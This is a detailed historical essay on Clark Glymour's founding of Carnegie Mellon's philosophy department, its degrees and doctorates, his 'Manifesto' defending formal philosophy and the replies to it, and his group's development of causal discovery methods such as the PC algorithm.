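# Clark Glymour and the building of Carnegie Mellon's philosophy department

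## How Carnegie Mellon came to have a philosophy department

Carnegie Mellon University, a private research university in Pittsburgh, opened a Department of Philosophy in the autumn of 1985. Its first head was the philosopher of science Clark Glymour, whom Carnegie Mellon had approached in 1984, when he was teaching at the neighboring University of Pittsburgh. The department specialized in logic, the philosophy of science and linguistics. Two research groups developed within it. One wrote algorithms that infer causes from data, and the other used mathematics to study what can be learned by different methods of inquiry. Both relied on formal methods, which use logic, probability, statistics and computation to state and answer philosophical questions. Both also worked on methodology, the study of how people should conduct inquiry and which methods lead to true conclusions.

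Glymour, born in California in 1942, studied chemistry and philosophy at the University of New Mexico and took his doctorate in the history and philosophy of science at Indiana University in 1969. He won tenure at Princeton, gave it up in 1976 for the University of Oklahoma, spent a year at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and came to Pittsburgh in 1979. In *Theory and Evidence* (1980), his main book of those years, he tried to explain how data can bear on a hypothesis about quantities that nobody has measured. His answer, which he called bootstrapping, was that scientists use some parts of a theory to compute the unmeasured quantities from the data, and then check whether the computed values fit the hypothesis. He later told Jan Sprenger (2013), who interviewed him for the newsletter *The Reasoner*, that he had tried to do everything in full generality in formal logic, had not been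 a good enough logician for it, and had not urged a student to read the book in decades. He still thought the problem was the right one, but he had come to treat it as a problem of search or estimation.

Most of the story of the founding comes from Glymour. Near his retirement the university asked him for an oral history, but he preferred to write a memoir, Carnegie Mellon University's *An Academic Biography*, dated May 10, 2019. He warns in it that his viewpoint is very personal and that he does not remember many dates. Other records support much of his account, though they support it less well on who did what and when.

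### The search and the offer

According to Glymour, Carnegie Mellon's president, Richard Cyert, wanted a philosophy department because the university wanted a chapter of Phi Beta Kappa, the oldest honor society for the liberal arts and sciences in the United States. Glymour said the society granted chapters only to institutions with a philosophy department. He had given Sprenger the same explanation six years earlier, saying his task was to "buy CMU a philosophy department". Both accounts come from Glymour, so neither corroborates the other. Even if a department was required, having one did not quickly bring a chapter. Phi Beta Kappa installed its Carnegie Mellon chapter on April 30, 1995, almost ten years after the department opened.

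Carnegie Mellon taught philosophy before it had a philosophy department. The philosopher Preston Covey joined the faculty in 1973 and directed a Philosophy Program within a joint Department of History and Philosophy from 1982 to 1985, according to Jonathan Potts's obituary in Carnegie Mellon Today, *University Mourns Death of Professor Preston Covey* (2006). Glymour, who calls that department History, remembers several people there who taught introductory philosophy in small sections.

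Glymour writes that Cyert, the university's president, wanted the new department to focus on logic and the philosophy of the social sciences. A much earlier source supports him. The publisher's description of *Acting and Reflecting* (Sieg 1989), a volume that came out of the department's inauguration, gives the focus as logic "broadly conceived", the philosophy of science, especially of the social sciences, and linguistics. A looser version of the brief also circulates at the university. In *30 Years of Philosophy at CMU* (Dandoy 2015), David Danks, who was then head of the department, recalled Cyert's instruction that it could become whatever it liked, provided its members were the best in the world at it. Danks joined the faculty years after the founding and must have heard this second hand. Cyert could easily have said both things, but there is better evidence for the brief that names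 subjects.

The search committee included the logician and computer scientist Dana Scott, the statisticians Jay Kadane and Stephen Fienberg, and Covey. Scott had been Glymour's senior colleague at Princeton. Kadane and Fienberg had wanted for some time to hire Teddy Seidenfeld, a philosopher of statistics who collaborated with Kadane. They knew that Glymour had admired Seidenfeld since a brief period when both men taught at Pittsburgh, and they expected Seidenfeld to get an offer if Glymour ran the department. A rival candidate, an able philosopher by Glymour's account, explained to the committee how philosophy addressed each member's specialty. The committee found this too calculating and chose Glymour.

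Glymour had little obvious reason to accept the offer. He held a comfortable post in one of the country's best-ranked philosophy departments, and the new salary was only somewhat higher. Cyert's two subjects were minor interests of Glymour's, and he expected to have to dismiss most of the existing philosophy teachers. Patrick Crecine, the academic vice-president, promised him "eight to twelve" positions, but Glymour did not trust the promise. Cyert made a better impression. At an open meeting with the faculty, he invited criticism and answered it with reasons, and Glymour thought he could work with him.

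Hiring settled the matter. At Pittsburgh, three graduate students, Kevin Kelly, Richard Scheines and Peter Spirtes, were helping Glymour write programs to determine which causal explanations could account for a set of data. He knew he could not continue the project alone after they graduated. Carnegie Mellon offered him an almost free hand in appointments, so he could take them with him. He also connects the decision with a question that had occupied him since he was fifteen, about where the limits of possible knowledge lie and how people can get closer to them. The practical reason seems to have been the stronger, and he told Sprenger that he needed the resources to keep his collaborators.

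### The first appointments

Glymour began recruiting in 1984, before he had left the University of Pittsburgh. Carnegie Mellon gave him an office at the back of the English department. He moved the philosophy teachers from History into it and insisted on meeting the dean, Charles Kiesler, there so that Kiesler would always see five people packed into one room. The department got more space, though Glymour does not claim to know whether the crowding was the reason. He bought desks and chairs in used-furniture stores, and he and one of his daughters painted the offices because the department could not pay for campus painters.

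Seidenfeld, by then at Washington University in St. Louis, accepted an offer. Scott then suggested Wilfried Sieg, a young logician at Columbia University who he knew wanted to raise his children outside New York. Sieg specialized in proof theory, the branch of logic that treats proofs as mathematical objects. According to the bookseller Hoepli's author note, he had taught at Columbia since 1977 and came to Carnegie Mellon in 1985 as a founding member of the department.

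Spirtes and Kelly came next, though Glymour's memoir reads as if they were there when the department opened, listing them with Seidenfeld and Sieg as the four new colleagues with whom he was "in business". Simmons (2021), in *Peter Spirtes To Head Carnegie Mellon's Department of Philosophy*, dates Spirtes's arrival on the faculty to 1987, although the dean she quotes calls him a founding member. The directory PhilPeople dates Kelly's Pittsburgh dissertation, on the automated discovery of universal theories, to 1986, so he had not finished his doctorate when the department opened. Either man may have worked there in a lesser role before his regular appointment.

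Scheines took longer. He finished his doctorate under Glymour in 1987, according to Carnegie Mellon University's profile, *Richard Scheines*. Glymour told Sprenger that he had hired his student collaborators as assistant professors, but he clarifies in the memoir that Scheines lived on grant money at first and became an assistant professor later.

These appointments also show how much of a free hand Glymour had. Kadane and Fienberg were interested in Seidenfeld before there was a head to hire him, and Scott found Sieg. Glymour was glad to have both and made the offers, but of his first four colleagues, he had brought only Spirtes and Kelly to the university's notice himself.

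Glymour had expected to dismiss the teachers he inherited from History, but instead he told them that they would be neither reappointed nor promoted unless they published good papers. By his account, all of them except David Carrier, who had tenure, left before they came up for either. He must not have been counting Covey, the director of the old program, who stayed and was an associate professor of philosophy when he died in 2006. Carrier eventually moved to Case Western. Glymour regretted losing Ernie Alleva, who gave a great deal of time to undergraduates, but he did not think he could set a new standard for philosophy with teachers who did not publish. He also combined the inherited teachers' small sections into one large introductory class, which freed his new colleagues to teach other courses.

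Glymour has described two rules for staffing. One is that a member's research must have a substantive bearing on mathematics, empirical science or public policy. He told Sprenger in 2013 that this was the department's "one unique qualification for appointments", though he may have put it into those words long after 1985. The department followed a similar rule from the beginning, since he writes that all four of his first colleagues shared his view that real philosophy is not divorced from the mathematical and empirical sciences. Public policy is not part of that earlier view and was perhaps added later, with the department's work in applied ethics.

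Glymour's other rule was that every member should have colleagues in the department who shared his or her research interests. Spirtes and Kelly met it at once, since they had come to continue a common project. It held less well for Seidenfeld, because his collaborator, Kadane, was in Statistics. The rule had its largest effect in a field that Cyert had not asked for.

### The computational linguists

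David Evans was an assistant professor in the English department who worked on computational linguistics, the study of language with computer models. When he came up for reappointment after two years, the department wanted to let him go. According to Glymour, the head of English objected that Evans collaborated with computer scientists, particularly Scott, and with nobody in English. Glymour, who was already attending the college's meetings of department heads, thought this was an absurd complaint about a computational linguist. The head of Psychology suggested moving Evans to the philosophy department that was about to open, and Glymour agreed.

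*David Evans* (2014), a biography on the site of the Stanford research program mediaX, fits this account fairly well. According to the biography, Evans joined Carnegie Mellon in 1983, which puts a two-year review at about the right time, and set up a Computational Linguistics Program in 1985 and a laboratory in 1986. Linguistics was thus part of the department almost from the start, which explains why it appears beside Cyert's two subjects in the description of *Acting and Reflecting*.

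Evans argued for more computational linguists. Under the rule about shared interests he had a good case, and Glymour took it up. Evans, Glymour and Scott met with Cyert and Crecine and asked for three new positions. Cyert agreed on the spot and told Crecine to find the money, but months passed without it. Glymour then emailed every department head in the university and every administrator he knew of. He gave the date of the meeting, reported that the president had authorized three appointments, and announced that he was going ahead with them. The money then arrived. In building the department, Glymour could choose people freely but had to fight for their salaries, and Cyert's word counted for more than the administration below him.

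The department hired three computational linguists and eventually a fourth. Relations with them were difficult, by Glymour's account, and in time all but one left the university. The one who stayed moved to Carnegie Mellon's Language Technologies Institute when it formed. Philosophy kept the salaries, and later used them, along with the positions left open by Carrier's resignation and Covey's death, to make appointments in logic, the philosophy of science, ethics and, once more, linguistics. The philosophy of the social sciences, the other half of Cyert's brief, had a weaker start. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher who worked on economics, joined the department and then left for Wisconsin.

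### Who founded it, and when

Accounts differ on who founded the department. Glymour describes himself as the only founder, saying that the university approached him and gave him a nearly free hand, and that he hired everyone else. In the anniversary article, Dandoy writes that in 1985 the university asked three philosophers, Glymour, Seidenfeld and Sieg, to establish the department. In Covey's obituary, Potts credits Covey with overseeing the program's "inauguration as a full department in 1986", and John Lehoczky, the dean when Covey died, called him a founder.

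The three versions conflict less than they seem to. According to the records, the three philosophers Dandoy names headed the new department in 1985, before Spirtes was appointed and before Kelly had his degree. Her list of who was there at the start is probably better than the memoir's. But it is misleading about how they came to be there, because Glymour had the job first and made the other two their offers, which nobody seems to dispute.

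Covey's claim is harder to weigh. He ran the program from which the department grew and sat on the committee that chose the new department's head, so he had a hand in the founding before Glymour did. The memoir mentions him only as a member of that committee and, much later, when his position fell vacant, which seems to understate his role. But he became executive director of the university's Center for the Design of Educational Computing in 1985 and its director in 1986, so he probably was not also running the new department. Most likely, Covey oversaw the old program's change into a department while Glymour recruited the people who would replace most of its staff.

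Carnegie Mellon approached Glymour in 1984, and he began to hire. The department began in the fall of 1985. It held a daylong celebration for its inauguration on April 5, 1986, which is presumably the source of the year in Covey's obituary.

That celebration is the best evidence of what the founders thought they were doing, because it does not depend on anyone's memory decades later. The philosophers Patrick Suppes and Thomas Schwartz gave the keynote addresses, members of the department ran seminars, and Scott moderated a panel on the computational model of the mind, the idea that thinking is a kind of computation. Sieg edited the expanded contributions as *Acting and Reflecting: The Interdisciplinary Turn in Philosophy*. The contributors included Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of Carnegie Mellon's pioneers of artificial intelligence; the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Haugeland;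 and the psychologist Jay McClelland. Isaac Levi wrote a postscript.

The middle part of the book, "Working", reports research in progress, with chapters on decision theory, general equilibrium theories in economics, David Hilbert's program for the foundations of mathematics, a model of how learners acquire grammar, and the causal project from Pittsburgh. Nearly all of this fits either Cyert's brief or the linguistics that came with Evans. The exception is "Pale Fire Solved", a chapter in aesthetics named after Vladimir Nabokov's novel, so the test that work should bear on mathematics, science or policy cannot yet have applied to everyone in 1986.

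Glymour's essay in the volume, "Philosophy and the Academy" (1990), opens by comparing philosophy among the humanities to "some kangaroo among the cattle". He thought philosophy really was an awkward fit there, because the philosophical tradition had met the demands of its own questions so well. The comparison had some basis at Carnegie Mellon, where his first office was at the back of the English department.

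Glymour was head for five years and then, gladly by his own account, gave the job to Seidenfeld. He doesn't say when, but it would have been 1989 if he was counting from the start of recruiting, or 1990 if he was counting from the department's opening. Sieg became head in 1994, so Seidenfeld served for four or five years.

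## What the department taught and how Glymour defended formal philosophy

### The introductory course

Every semester Glymour taught a single introductory class of about two hundred students. He could not run a department, lecture and mark all the exams himself, and he had no money for graders. In his memoir for Carnegie Mellon University, he traces his solution to Princeton, where ambitious students took careful notes in his logic classes and sold them to classmates. He had allowed this as long as he could correct the notes first, until the Princeton faculty voted to forbid it. At Carnegie Mellon he sold the notes himself and used the profits to hire a grader from the University of Pittsburgh. He thinks the department would probably not exist if there had been an internet then, presumably because students would have shared the notes for free.

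After five years the notes became a textbook. Glymour does not name it, but it is almost certainly *Thinking Things Through* (MIT Press, 1992). The date fits, and the book follows old philosophical questions into modern logic, statistics and computer science, much as the course used the history of philosophy to teach reasoning. Students did many problems. In most they applied a definition to a clear case, and some needed a little formal reasoning.

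To find out whether this helped, Glymour borrowed questions from the Law School Admission Test, the standard entrance exam for American law schools. He chose it because most of its questions call for elementary logic or consistent use of definitions. Students answered one set of questions at the start of the course and a different set in the final exam. Because students ended up in the fall or winter class more or less at random, he compared the fall class's scores at the end of the course with the winter class's scores before it began. He also tested the winter class again at the end. He reports a 20% improvement.

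Comparing the two classes was a good idea because a simple before-and-after test cannot separate the effect of a course from the effect of a semester at university. Most of the winter students had presumably spent the fall at Carnegie Mellon too, so at their first test they differed from the fall students mainly in not having taken the course. Their second test showed whether the gain would repeat.

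The result still has other possible explanations. The final exam counted toward a grade and the first test probably did not, so students had more reason to try hard at the end. One set of questions may have been easier than the other. Glymour could have ruled this out by giving half the class the sets in the opposite order, but he does not mention doing so. Weak students who dropped the course would have missed the final, which would raise the average. He does not report how many students took the tests, how widely their scores varied, whether the gain lasted, or whether 20% means twenty percentage points or a fifth more correct answers. If nearly everyone in two classes of two hundred took part, chance is unlikely to explain a gain of that size, so motivation and question difficulty are bigger worries.

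Glymour proposed a similar test, with independent judges, for the writing course that the English department ran for every undergraduate, but the department dismissed the idea. He taught a section of the course and thought his students' writing improved, but he concedes that he had no judges either.

He eventually grew bored with his introductory course and prepared one on the history of western religion. But in his Carnegie Mellon profile, from about 2013, he still describes his teaching as mostly introductory undergraduate courses.

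### Logic and Computation

The department also has its own degrees. The one closest to the founders' interests is Logic and Computation, a Bachelor of Science degree that combines logic, computer science, statistics and philosophy. According to Carnegie Mellon's *Bachelor of Science in Logic and Computation*, students now start with three prerequisites in computer science, mathematics and statistics, then take seven core courses, including a senior thesis, and four advanced electives.

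Carnegie Mellon's *BHA-Logic & Computation* (2024) describes a shorter version of the program for students who combine it with one of the arts. The prerequisites are an introduction to programming, a course on mathematical concepts, and the philosophy department's own Logic and Mathematical Inquiry. The core includes two more programming courses, one on imperative programming, in which a program is a series of commands, and one on functional programming, in which a program is built from mathematical functions.

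The philosophy department teaches the other three core courses: Nature of Reason, Formal Logic, and Undecidability and Incompleteness. The name of the last refers to discoveries of the 1930s about the limits of formal reasoning. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic, and that a computer could list, leaves some arithmetical statements neither provable nor refutable. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is logically valid. (First-order logic is the standard logical language for statements about "all" or "some" objects.)

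Half of these eight courses come from other departments. For their electives, students choose at least three advanced courses that use logical or computational tools, in fields such as linguistics, psychology or statistics. Two students could therefore take the same core and study quite different subjects in their electives.

It is unclear who designed the Logic and Computation degree. Glymour had expected that starting a department would mean creating a curriculum, but his memoir mentions the degree only because one of his daughters took it. He writes that "we" introduced later majors in linguistics and in ethics, history and public policy, so he doesn't claim sole credit for those either. Carnegie Mellon's *Undergraduate Philosophy Programs* lists four majors: these two, Logic and Computation, and general philosophy.

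### The doctorates

The department also offers three doctorates, which differ mainly in the careers they prepare students for. According to Carnegie Mellon's *Doctorate Programs*, the doctorate in Philosophy is for future academic philosophers. Logic, Computation and Methodology (LCM) is mainly for people who want to work outside philosophy, in another academic field or in industry. Pure and Applied Logic (PAL), which the department shares with mathematics and computer science, is for people who want a career in mathematics but share the philosophers' interests in logic.

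Students in the Philosophy program write a master's thesis by the middle of their third year. LCM students can instead earn a master's degree in another discipline, and they specialize in a field such as statistics or machine learning. PAL students, however, must have a master's degree in mathematics or computer science, according to Carnegie Mellon's *PhD in Pure and Applied Logic*. That degree usually takes eight graduate courses out of about twelve in all. The rest are two first-year seminars, some short courses in formal methods and one philosophy course outside the student's specialty.

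Carnegie Mellon's *Ph.D. Alumni* gives a rough idea of when graduate teaching began. The earliest doctorates it lists, from 1991, are in computational linguistics, the field that Evans had brought with him. The department has since discontinued that degree, after seven graduates. Four students in other subjects finished master's theses in May 1993, which suggests that they had started by about 1991. The list does not separate LCM from PAL, so it cannot show when either began.

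The department awarded its first doctorates outside linguistics in 1996, to Christopher Meek and Thomas Richardson, who wrote dissertations on causal and statistical models under Spirtes and Glymour. Both took jobs outside philosophy, Meek at Microsoft Research and Richardson in the statistics department at the University of Washington, which he later chaired. A more recent graduate, Adam Brodie, became an analyst for the Houston Astros baseball team.

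The list has sixty doctorates from 1996 to 2023, excluding those in computational linguistics. Glymour supervised or helped to supervise nine of them. Logicians, including Sieg, Steve Awodey and Jeremy Avigad, supervised about twenty. Glymour's students were important early on, but others did most of the department's doctoral training.

### Teaching software and the summer school

Sieg also led the department's work on teaching software. He founded the Laboratory for Symbolic and Educational Computing in 1996 and ran it with Scheines until 2005, according to Carnegie Mellon's *Laboratory for Symbolic and Educational Computing*. Seidenfeld later became co-director. The laboratory's staff program algorithms central to the department's research, turn them into tools for other researchers, and use the tools in interactive courses that run entirely on the web. John Byrnes, one of Sieg's doctoral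 students, wrote his dissertation on methods of searching for proofs and worked at the laboratory as a research associate. Computer-taught courses presumably also need fewer graders, whose cost had driven Glymour to sell his lecture notes.

Since 2006 the department has also run a three-week summer school for undergraduates from Carnegie Mellon and other universities. It teaches logic and formal epistemology, the study of knowledge in precise mathematical and computational terms. Avigad and Danks directed the school in 2009 and 2010. According to a report on Grantome, a database of research grants, they accepted 34 of 94 applicants in 2009, and 28 came. In 2010 they accepted 31 of 105, and all came. A different member of the department taught each week. Glymour taught a week on logic and scientific inquiry in 2010, and other weeks covered decisions and games, computability, and the use of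 logic to verify proofs and programs. The university planned to pay for the 2012 school itself, without the grant.

### The Manifesto

In December 2011 Glymour posted online a short defense of this kind of philosophy, titled "Manifesto". Brian Leiter, a philosopher at the University of Chicago whose blog many philosophers read, thought he had provoked it. Leiter (2011) recalled remarking in passing that Carnegie Mellon's philosophy department was idiosyncratic, though very good at what it did.

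Part of Glymour's argument is about money. He imagined himself as a university administrator with a shrinking budget. He would not cut biology or computer engineering, but he would notice that the philosophers, who seemed smart, influenced only one another, and conclude that the university could do without them. He would think differently if the department brought in a million dollars a year in grants and fellowships, produced work that people in several other subjects used, and taught the traditional subject well to undergraduates. Glymour himself had put years of work into his introductory course.

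His other argument is about method. Philosophers can use the results of experiments, but their own contribution comes mostly from thinking. Glymour held that they have four tools for this: opinion, logic, mathematics, and the theory and practice of computation. He complained that most philosophers use only opinion, which they call intuition, and do not teach their graduate students to use anything else. He compared this to walking on one's fingertips despite having perfectly good legs, though he did not consider such work always worthless.

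Glymour cited the work of the philosopher and logician Haim Gaifman as one example of what the other tools can do. Philosophers and statisticians often want to assign probabilities to statements, but it is not obvious how to do so consistently in a language rich enough for science, in which a single statement can be about infinitely many things. Gaifman showed how, and worked out what a person who reasons this way can and cannot learn.

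Glymour later made the same argument by comparing Plato with Aristotle, in an interview that Leiter (2018) excerpted in *Carnegie-Mellon’s Clark Glymour interviewed*. In his view, Plato left analyses, counterexamples and a great deal of metaphysics but nothing effective on how to acquire true beliefs, whereas Aristotle left a logic and a method of inquiry.

The Manifesto also holds that philosophy departments should shelter outsiders to the science of their day who ask questions that scientists' training keeps them from seeing. This purpose is hard to reconcile with the emphasis on grants, because established scientists judge many grant applications and an outsider is unlikely to impress them. A department could support its outsiders with money that other members bring in, but one could then learn little about the outsiders' work from the department's grant income.

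### Replies to the Manifesto

Leiter called the Manifesto "curiously unselfconscious" and summed it up as the view that a philosophy department should be judged by whether computer scientists take it seriously. This is a little unfair, since Glymour had several subjects in mind and cared about teaching too. But Leiter had found a weakness in Glymour's reliance on people outside philosophy to judge its worth. A historian of philosophy may do excellent work that no scientist has reason to cite, so scientists' lack of interest is poor evidence against it.

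Hannes Leitgeb, the head of the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy (MCMP), defended formal methods more modestly. His *Scientific Philosophy, Mathematical Philosophy, and All That* (2013) suggested that mathematical philosophy might be one important way of doing philosophy, and argued that in certain cases philosophers need mathematics to make progress. MCMP's *Mathematical Philosophy* likewise says that the center does not aim to reduce philosophy to mathematics or natural science. In the online discussion that followed the Manifesto, Leitgeb added that formal tools have no value in themselves, since people can use them incorrectly, needlessly or just to show off. He was sure that Glymour would agree.

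Leitgeb's position keeps most of what is convincing in Glymour's argument about method. Defending it requires only some problems that philosophers could not have solved without mathematics, and Gaifman's is a good candidate. To support his complaint about the profession, Glymour also has to show that most philosophers would do better work if they learned these tools. Some philosophers who used formal methods themselves feared that the Manifesto would put off colleagues who might otherwise have been sympathetic.

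A simpler problem with the argument about grants is that philosophers of very different kinds win them. Critics pointed out that Alfred Mele had recently received several million dollars for work on free will, and John Hawthorne a similarly large grant for the epistemology of religion. Both grants came from the John Templeton Foundation, which funds research on religion and other large questions. By Glymour's standard, an administrator should be delighted with both projects, though neither was the kind of work Glymour was promoting. Counting readers would not help him either, since popular books that apply philosophy to films and television sell well. One reply on Glymour's behalf was that he meant grants as only one sign that other fields find a department's work useful. That seems a fair reading, but it makes grants much less important than the usefulness they are supposed to indicate.

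Other critics worried about what more grant-seeking would do to philosophy. Applications take time away from research, and funding agencies gain more say over what people study. Reviewers can also judge a finished paper better than a plan for one. But a philosopher who lived on grants pointed out that without them there would be fewer jobs in the field, and Scheines's start at Carnegie Mellon supports his point.

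### Grants, citations and rank

At the end of the memoir, Glymour writes that the department has the highest citation rate per faculty member of any philosophy department in the United States, and that a few years earlier it had ranked ninth in the country by "objective criteria". He also guesses that over the previous decade it won more grant money than all other American philosophy departments combined.

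The department has won large grants, and not only through Glymour's own research group. In 2014 the US Defense Department awarded $7.5 million to a team led by Awodey for research on homotopy type theory, a proposed new foundation for mathematics. The theory treats a proof that two things are equal like a path between two points in a space, and it suits proofs that computers check. Awodey had been working in the area for years, and his student Michael Warren finished a dissertation on it in 2008. Members of the department also shared in a causal discovery center funded by the National Institutes of Health.

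Even so, his guess looks too high. Templeton gave Mele's project at Florida State University about $4.4 million in 2010, and in 2012 it gave $5 million to John Martin Fischer, at the University of California, Riverside, for a project on immortality. Together those two grants exceed the Defense Department's, and other departments had many smaller ones. All three projects passed money on to researchers at other universities, so it is hard to say how much belongs to any one department. His more modest claim, that no single philosophy department can match Carnegie Mellon's grants, is much more plausible. Philosophy at Johns Hopkins University received a larger sum in 2018, when the investor Bill Miller gave it $75 million. The philosopher Jimmy Alfonso Licon describes this as the biggest gift of its kind, but it was a donation and not a research grant, so it does not count against Glymour.

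The claim about citations could well be true, but a few works can greatly raise an average per faculty member. Glymour reports almost 7,000 citations for *Causation, Prediction and Search*, the book he wrote with Spirtes and Scheines. In a department of twenty people, it alone would add almost 350 citations per person. Authors in statistics and computer science also tend to cite more recent work than philosophers do, which helps departments that publish in those fields. The high rate is good evidence that people in other fields use the department's work, as the Manifesto demanded, but weaker evidence that the typical member is unusually influential.

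Glymour does not name the ranking that placed the department ninth. He says it left out grants in humanities departments and that counting them would have put Carnegie Mellon first, but he gives no calculation. The best-known ranking of philosophy departments, the Philosophical Gourmet Report, is based on philosophers' ratings of one another's departments, and Leiter edited it for many years. It has generally placed Carnegie Mellon much lower than ninth overall, but near the top in decision theory and mathematical logic. Glymour had never tried to cover all of philosophy, and a department that covers only part of it is bound to do worse in an overall rating.

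## The causal discovery group

Glymour's causal project began before he moved to Pittsburgh, while he was on leave from Princeton in the mountains of western Virginia. He was reading two sociologists, Hubert Blalock and Herbert Costner, who had shown in a few simple cases that statistical patterns can distinguish one causal explanation from another. In his memoir for Carnegie Mellon University, he recalls wondering whether a computer could find every such pattern in a set of data and work out which explanations would account for them. Researchers now call this causal discovery and often do it without experiments.

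### From Blalock to *Discovering Causal Structure*

Blalock studied linear models, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus random noise. Suppose education affects health only by raising income. Education and health will be correlated, but the correlation will disappear once a researcher adjusts for income, whatever the size of the effects. If education also affects health directly, some correlation will normally remain. Blalock compared models in this way, but never with more than four variables.

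Costner worked on causes that nobody has measured, using an idea from the psychologist Charles Spearman. Suppose four test scores share one hidden cause, such as general ability, and nothing else connects them. The correlation between any two scores is then the product of their separate correlations with the hidden cause. If r₁₂ is the correlation between scores 1 and 2, and so on, it follows that

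r₁₂ × r₃₄ = r₁₃ × r₂₄ = r₁₄ × r₂₃,

because each product multiplies the same four numbers. Costner noticed that if scores 1 and 2 share one hidden cause while 3 and 4 share another, only the second equality has to hold. The correlations can therefore help to show whether there is one hidden cause or two. Spearman called these tetrad equations, and Glymour's group named its software Tetrad after them.

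At the University of Pittsburgh, Glymour bought a computer terminal and shared it with Kelly, Scheines and Spirtes. The four published *Discovering Causal Structure* in 1987. It gave a general algorithm for computing the tetrad equations that follow from any linear model without feedback loops. Their program started with a researcher's model and tested its equations against the data. It then searched for causal connections that, if added, would remove the failed equations and keep as many of the others as possible.

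In *Rabbit Hunting*, Glymour (1999) acknowledges the book's limits. The program needed a model to start from, and the group had no procedure for searching with Blalock's kind of pattern. In the only application with independent confirmation, the program correctly worked out the order of several questions on a well-known sociological questionnaire, and Glymour writes that "perhaps we were lucky."

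### The PC algorithm

A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows run from direct causes to their effects. The group still lacked a general way to tell from such a graph which variables should be independent. The computer scientist Judea Pearl supplied one in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988). (Glymour's interview with Sprenger misprints the date as 1998 and the title as *Patterns of Plausible Reasoning*.) Glymour says Pearl did not then accept that such graphs could describe causes. In a later account of the field, Spirtes, Glymour and colleagues credit Pearl and the statisticians Terry Speed and Steffen Lauritzen with parts of the theory that made a general method possible around 1990.

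Two variables are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. Variables A and B are conditionally independent given a third variable C if, once C is known, knowing B gives no further information about A, that is, if P(A | B, C) = P(A | C).

The PC algorithm needs several assumptions to infer causes from independence, and Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019) set them out in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*. The Markov assumption is that a variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything except its own direct and indirect effects. The faithfulness assumption is that the only independences are those that follow from the Markov assumption, so no two variables are independent just because two effects happen to cancel. The third assumption is that there are no hidden common causes, meaning that anything that directly causes two measured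 variables is also measured. The fourth is that there are no feedback loops.

Even with these assumptions, there are too many graphs to test one by one. Four variables form six pairs, and each pair can have an arrow in either direction or no arrow, which makes 3⁶ = 729 graphs. Of these, 543 are acyclic, meaning they have no loops. With ten variables, there are more than four quintillion acyclic graphs. Spirtes and Glymour worked on the problem day and night, spurred on by Gregory Cooper, who was working on it too. One afternoon, Glymour told Sprenger, Spirtes called him and said, "I think I see how we can do it." They published the PC algorithm in 1991.

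Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes illustrate PC with four variables. X and Y are independent and both cause Z, and Z causes W. X might be rainfall, Y a sprinkler on a timer, Z how wet a lawn is, and W how slippery it is. PC is not given this structure, so it starts by connecting every pair of variables, which makes six edges: X–Y, X–Z, X–W, Y–Z, Y–W and Z–W.

PC first tests whether each pair of variables is independent, ignoring the others. Rainfall gives no information about the sprinkler's timer, so PC removes X–Y. It then tests the remaining pairs given one other variable. Once the wetness of the lawn is known, neither rainfall nor the sprinkler gives further information about how slippery it is, so PC removes X–W and Y–W. Further tests remove nothing, which leaves X–Z, Y–Z and Z–W.

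Next PC finds the direction of each edge. X and Y each have an edge to Z but not to each other, and they were independent without taking Z into account. If Z caused both of them, or lay between them in a causal chain, they would have been correlated. So both arrows must point into Z (X → Z ← Y), which makes Z a collider, a variable where two arrows meet. The last edge is Z–W. If W caused Z, then Z would also be a collider between X and W, and X and W would have been independent without taking Z into account. They were not, so the arrow must run from Z to W. PC has found the right graph out of 543 without an experiment or any information about what happened first.

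PC could not have done this without the sprinkler. With only X, Z and W, the data would fit a chain from rainfall to slipperiness, a chain in the opposite direction, or a graph in which wetness causes both. All three imply the same independence, so PC would leave both edges without arrows. If its assumptions hold and the independence tests become reliable as data accumulate, PC is guaranteed to converge on the correct set of graphs that cannot be distinguished from the data, but the guarantee puts no bound on how much data this takes.

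PC is fast when each variable has few direct causes and effects, because when it tests a pair of variables, it conditions only on variables that still share an edge with one of them. According to Glymour and colleagues, it can handle at least tens of thousands of variables in such cases.

Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines presented the theory in full in *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993). The book also covers Fast Causal Inference (FCI), an algorithm related to PC that allows for hidden common causes. Fienberg, who had been on the committee that chose Glymour, helped persuade Springer to publish it. By Glymour's account, one referee missed the second half of the PC algorithm, which was on the next page, and urged rejection, saying PC could not possibly work. The university dismissed Glymour's request for help in patenting PC.

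### Cartwright, Humphreys and Freedman

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright had already attacked a forerunner of the faithfulness assumption in 1989. One disputed case was an experiment in which Texas and Georgia made monthly payments to randomly chosen people just released from prison. After a year, they had been rearrested at the same rate as people who had received nothing. The project's leaders still concluded that payments reduce crime. They supposed that the payments had discouraged people from working and that unemployment leads to crime, so the payments must also have reduced crime by exactly enough to offset this effect.

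Glymour's group thought it more likely that the payments had no effect. Cartwright objected that whether unemployment causes crime is an empirical question, and that nobody could interpret the results without answering it. In *Rabbit Hunting*, Glymour replied that if researchers always had to take exact cancellation seriously, no experiment could show that a treatment has no effect.

This is a good reply for exact cancellation, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Near-cancellation is a bigger problem, because in a limited sample a weak correlation can look like none. Ramsey, Andrews and Spirtes acknowledge in *Efficient Latent Variable Causal Discovery* (2025) that such cases can be common and can make an algorithm's results unstable.

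In 1996 the philosopher Paul Humphreys and the statistician David Freedman criticized *Causation, Prediction, and Search* in a review, *The Grand Leap* (reprinted 2009). They granted that the algorithms were computationally impressive but said that the group had "no real success stories to report". They also argued that the problem the algorithms solved was far removed from finding causes in imperfect data, and that the book did not settle old philosophical questions about what causation means. In *From Association to Causation via Regression* (1997), Freedman judged that social scientists had not succeeded either, after nearly a century of trying to deduce causes from regression models.

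Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines replied in the same journal in 1997, as did Kevin Korb and Chris Wallace. Humphreys and Freedman wrote in 1999 that the replies had not changed their minds.

The critics had a point about the shortage of success stories, since Glymour himself counted only one independently confirmed result in the 1987 book. Glymour could fairly answer that the usual practice was worse. Social scientists tested a favorite model and kept it if it passed, with no systematic way to find the many other models that might have passed the same test. That is a good reason to use search algorithms to suggest hypotheses, but not to believe whatever they suggest. By 2019, Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes could list applications in genomics, ecology, medicine and other fields, often with predictions checked by experiment or something close to it.

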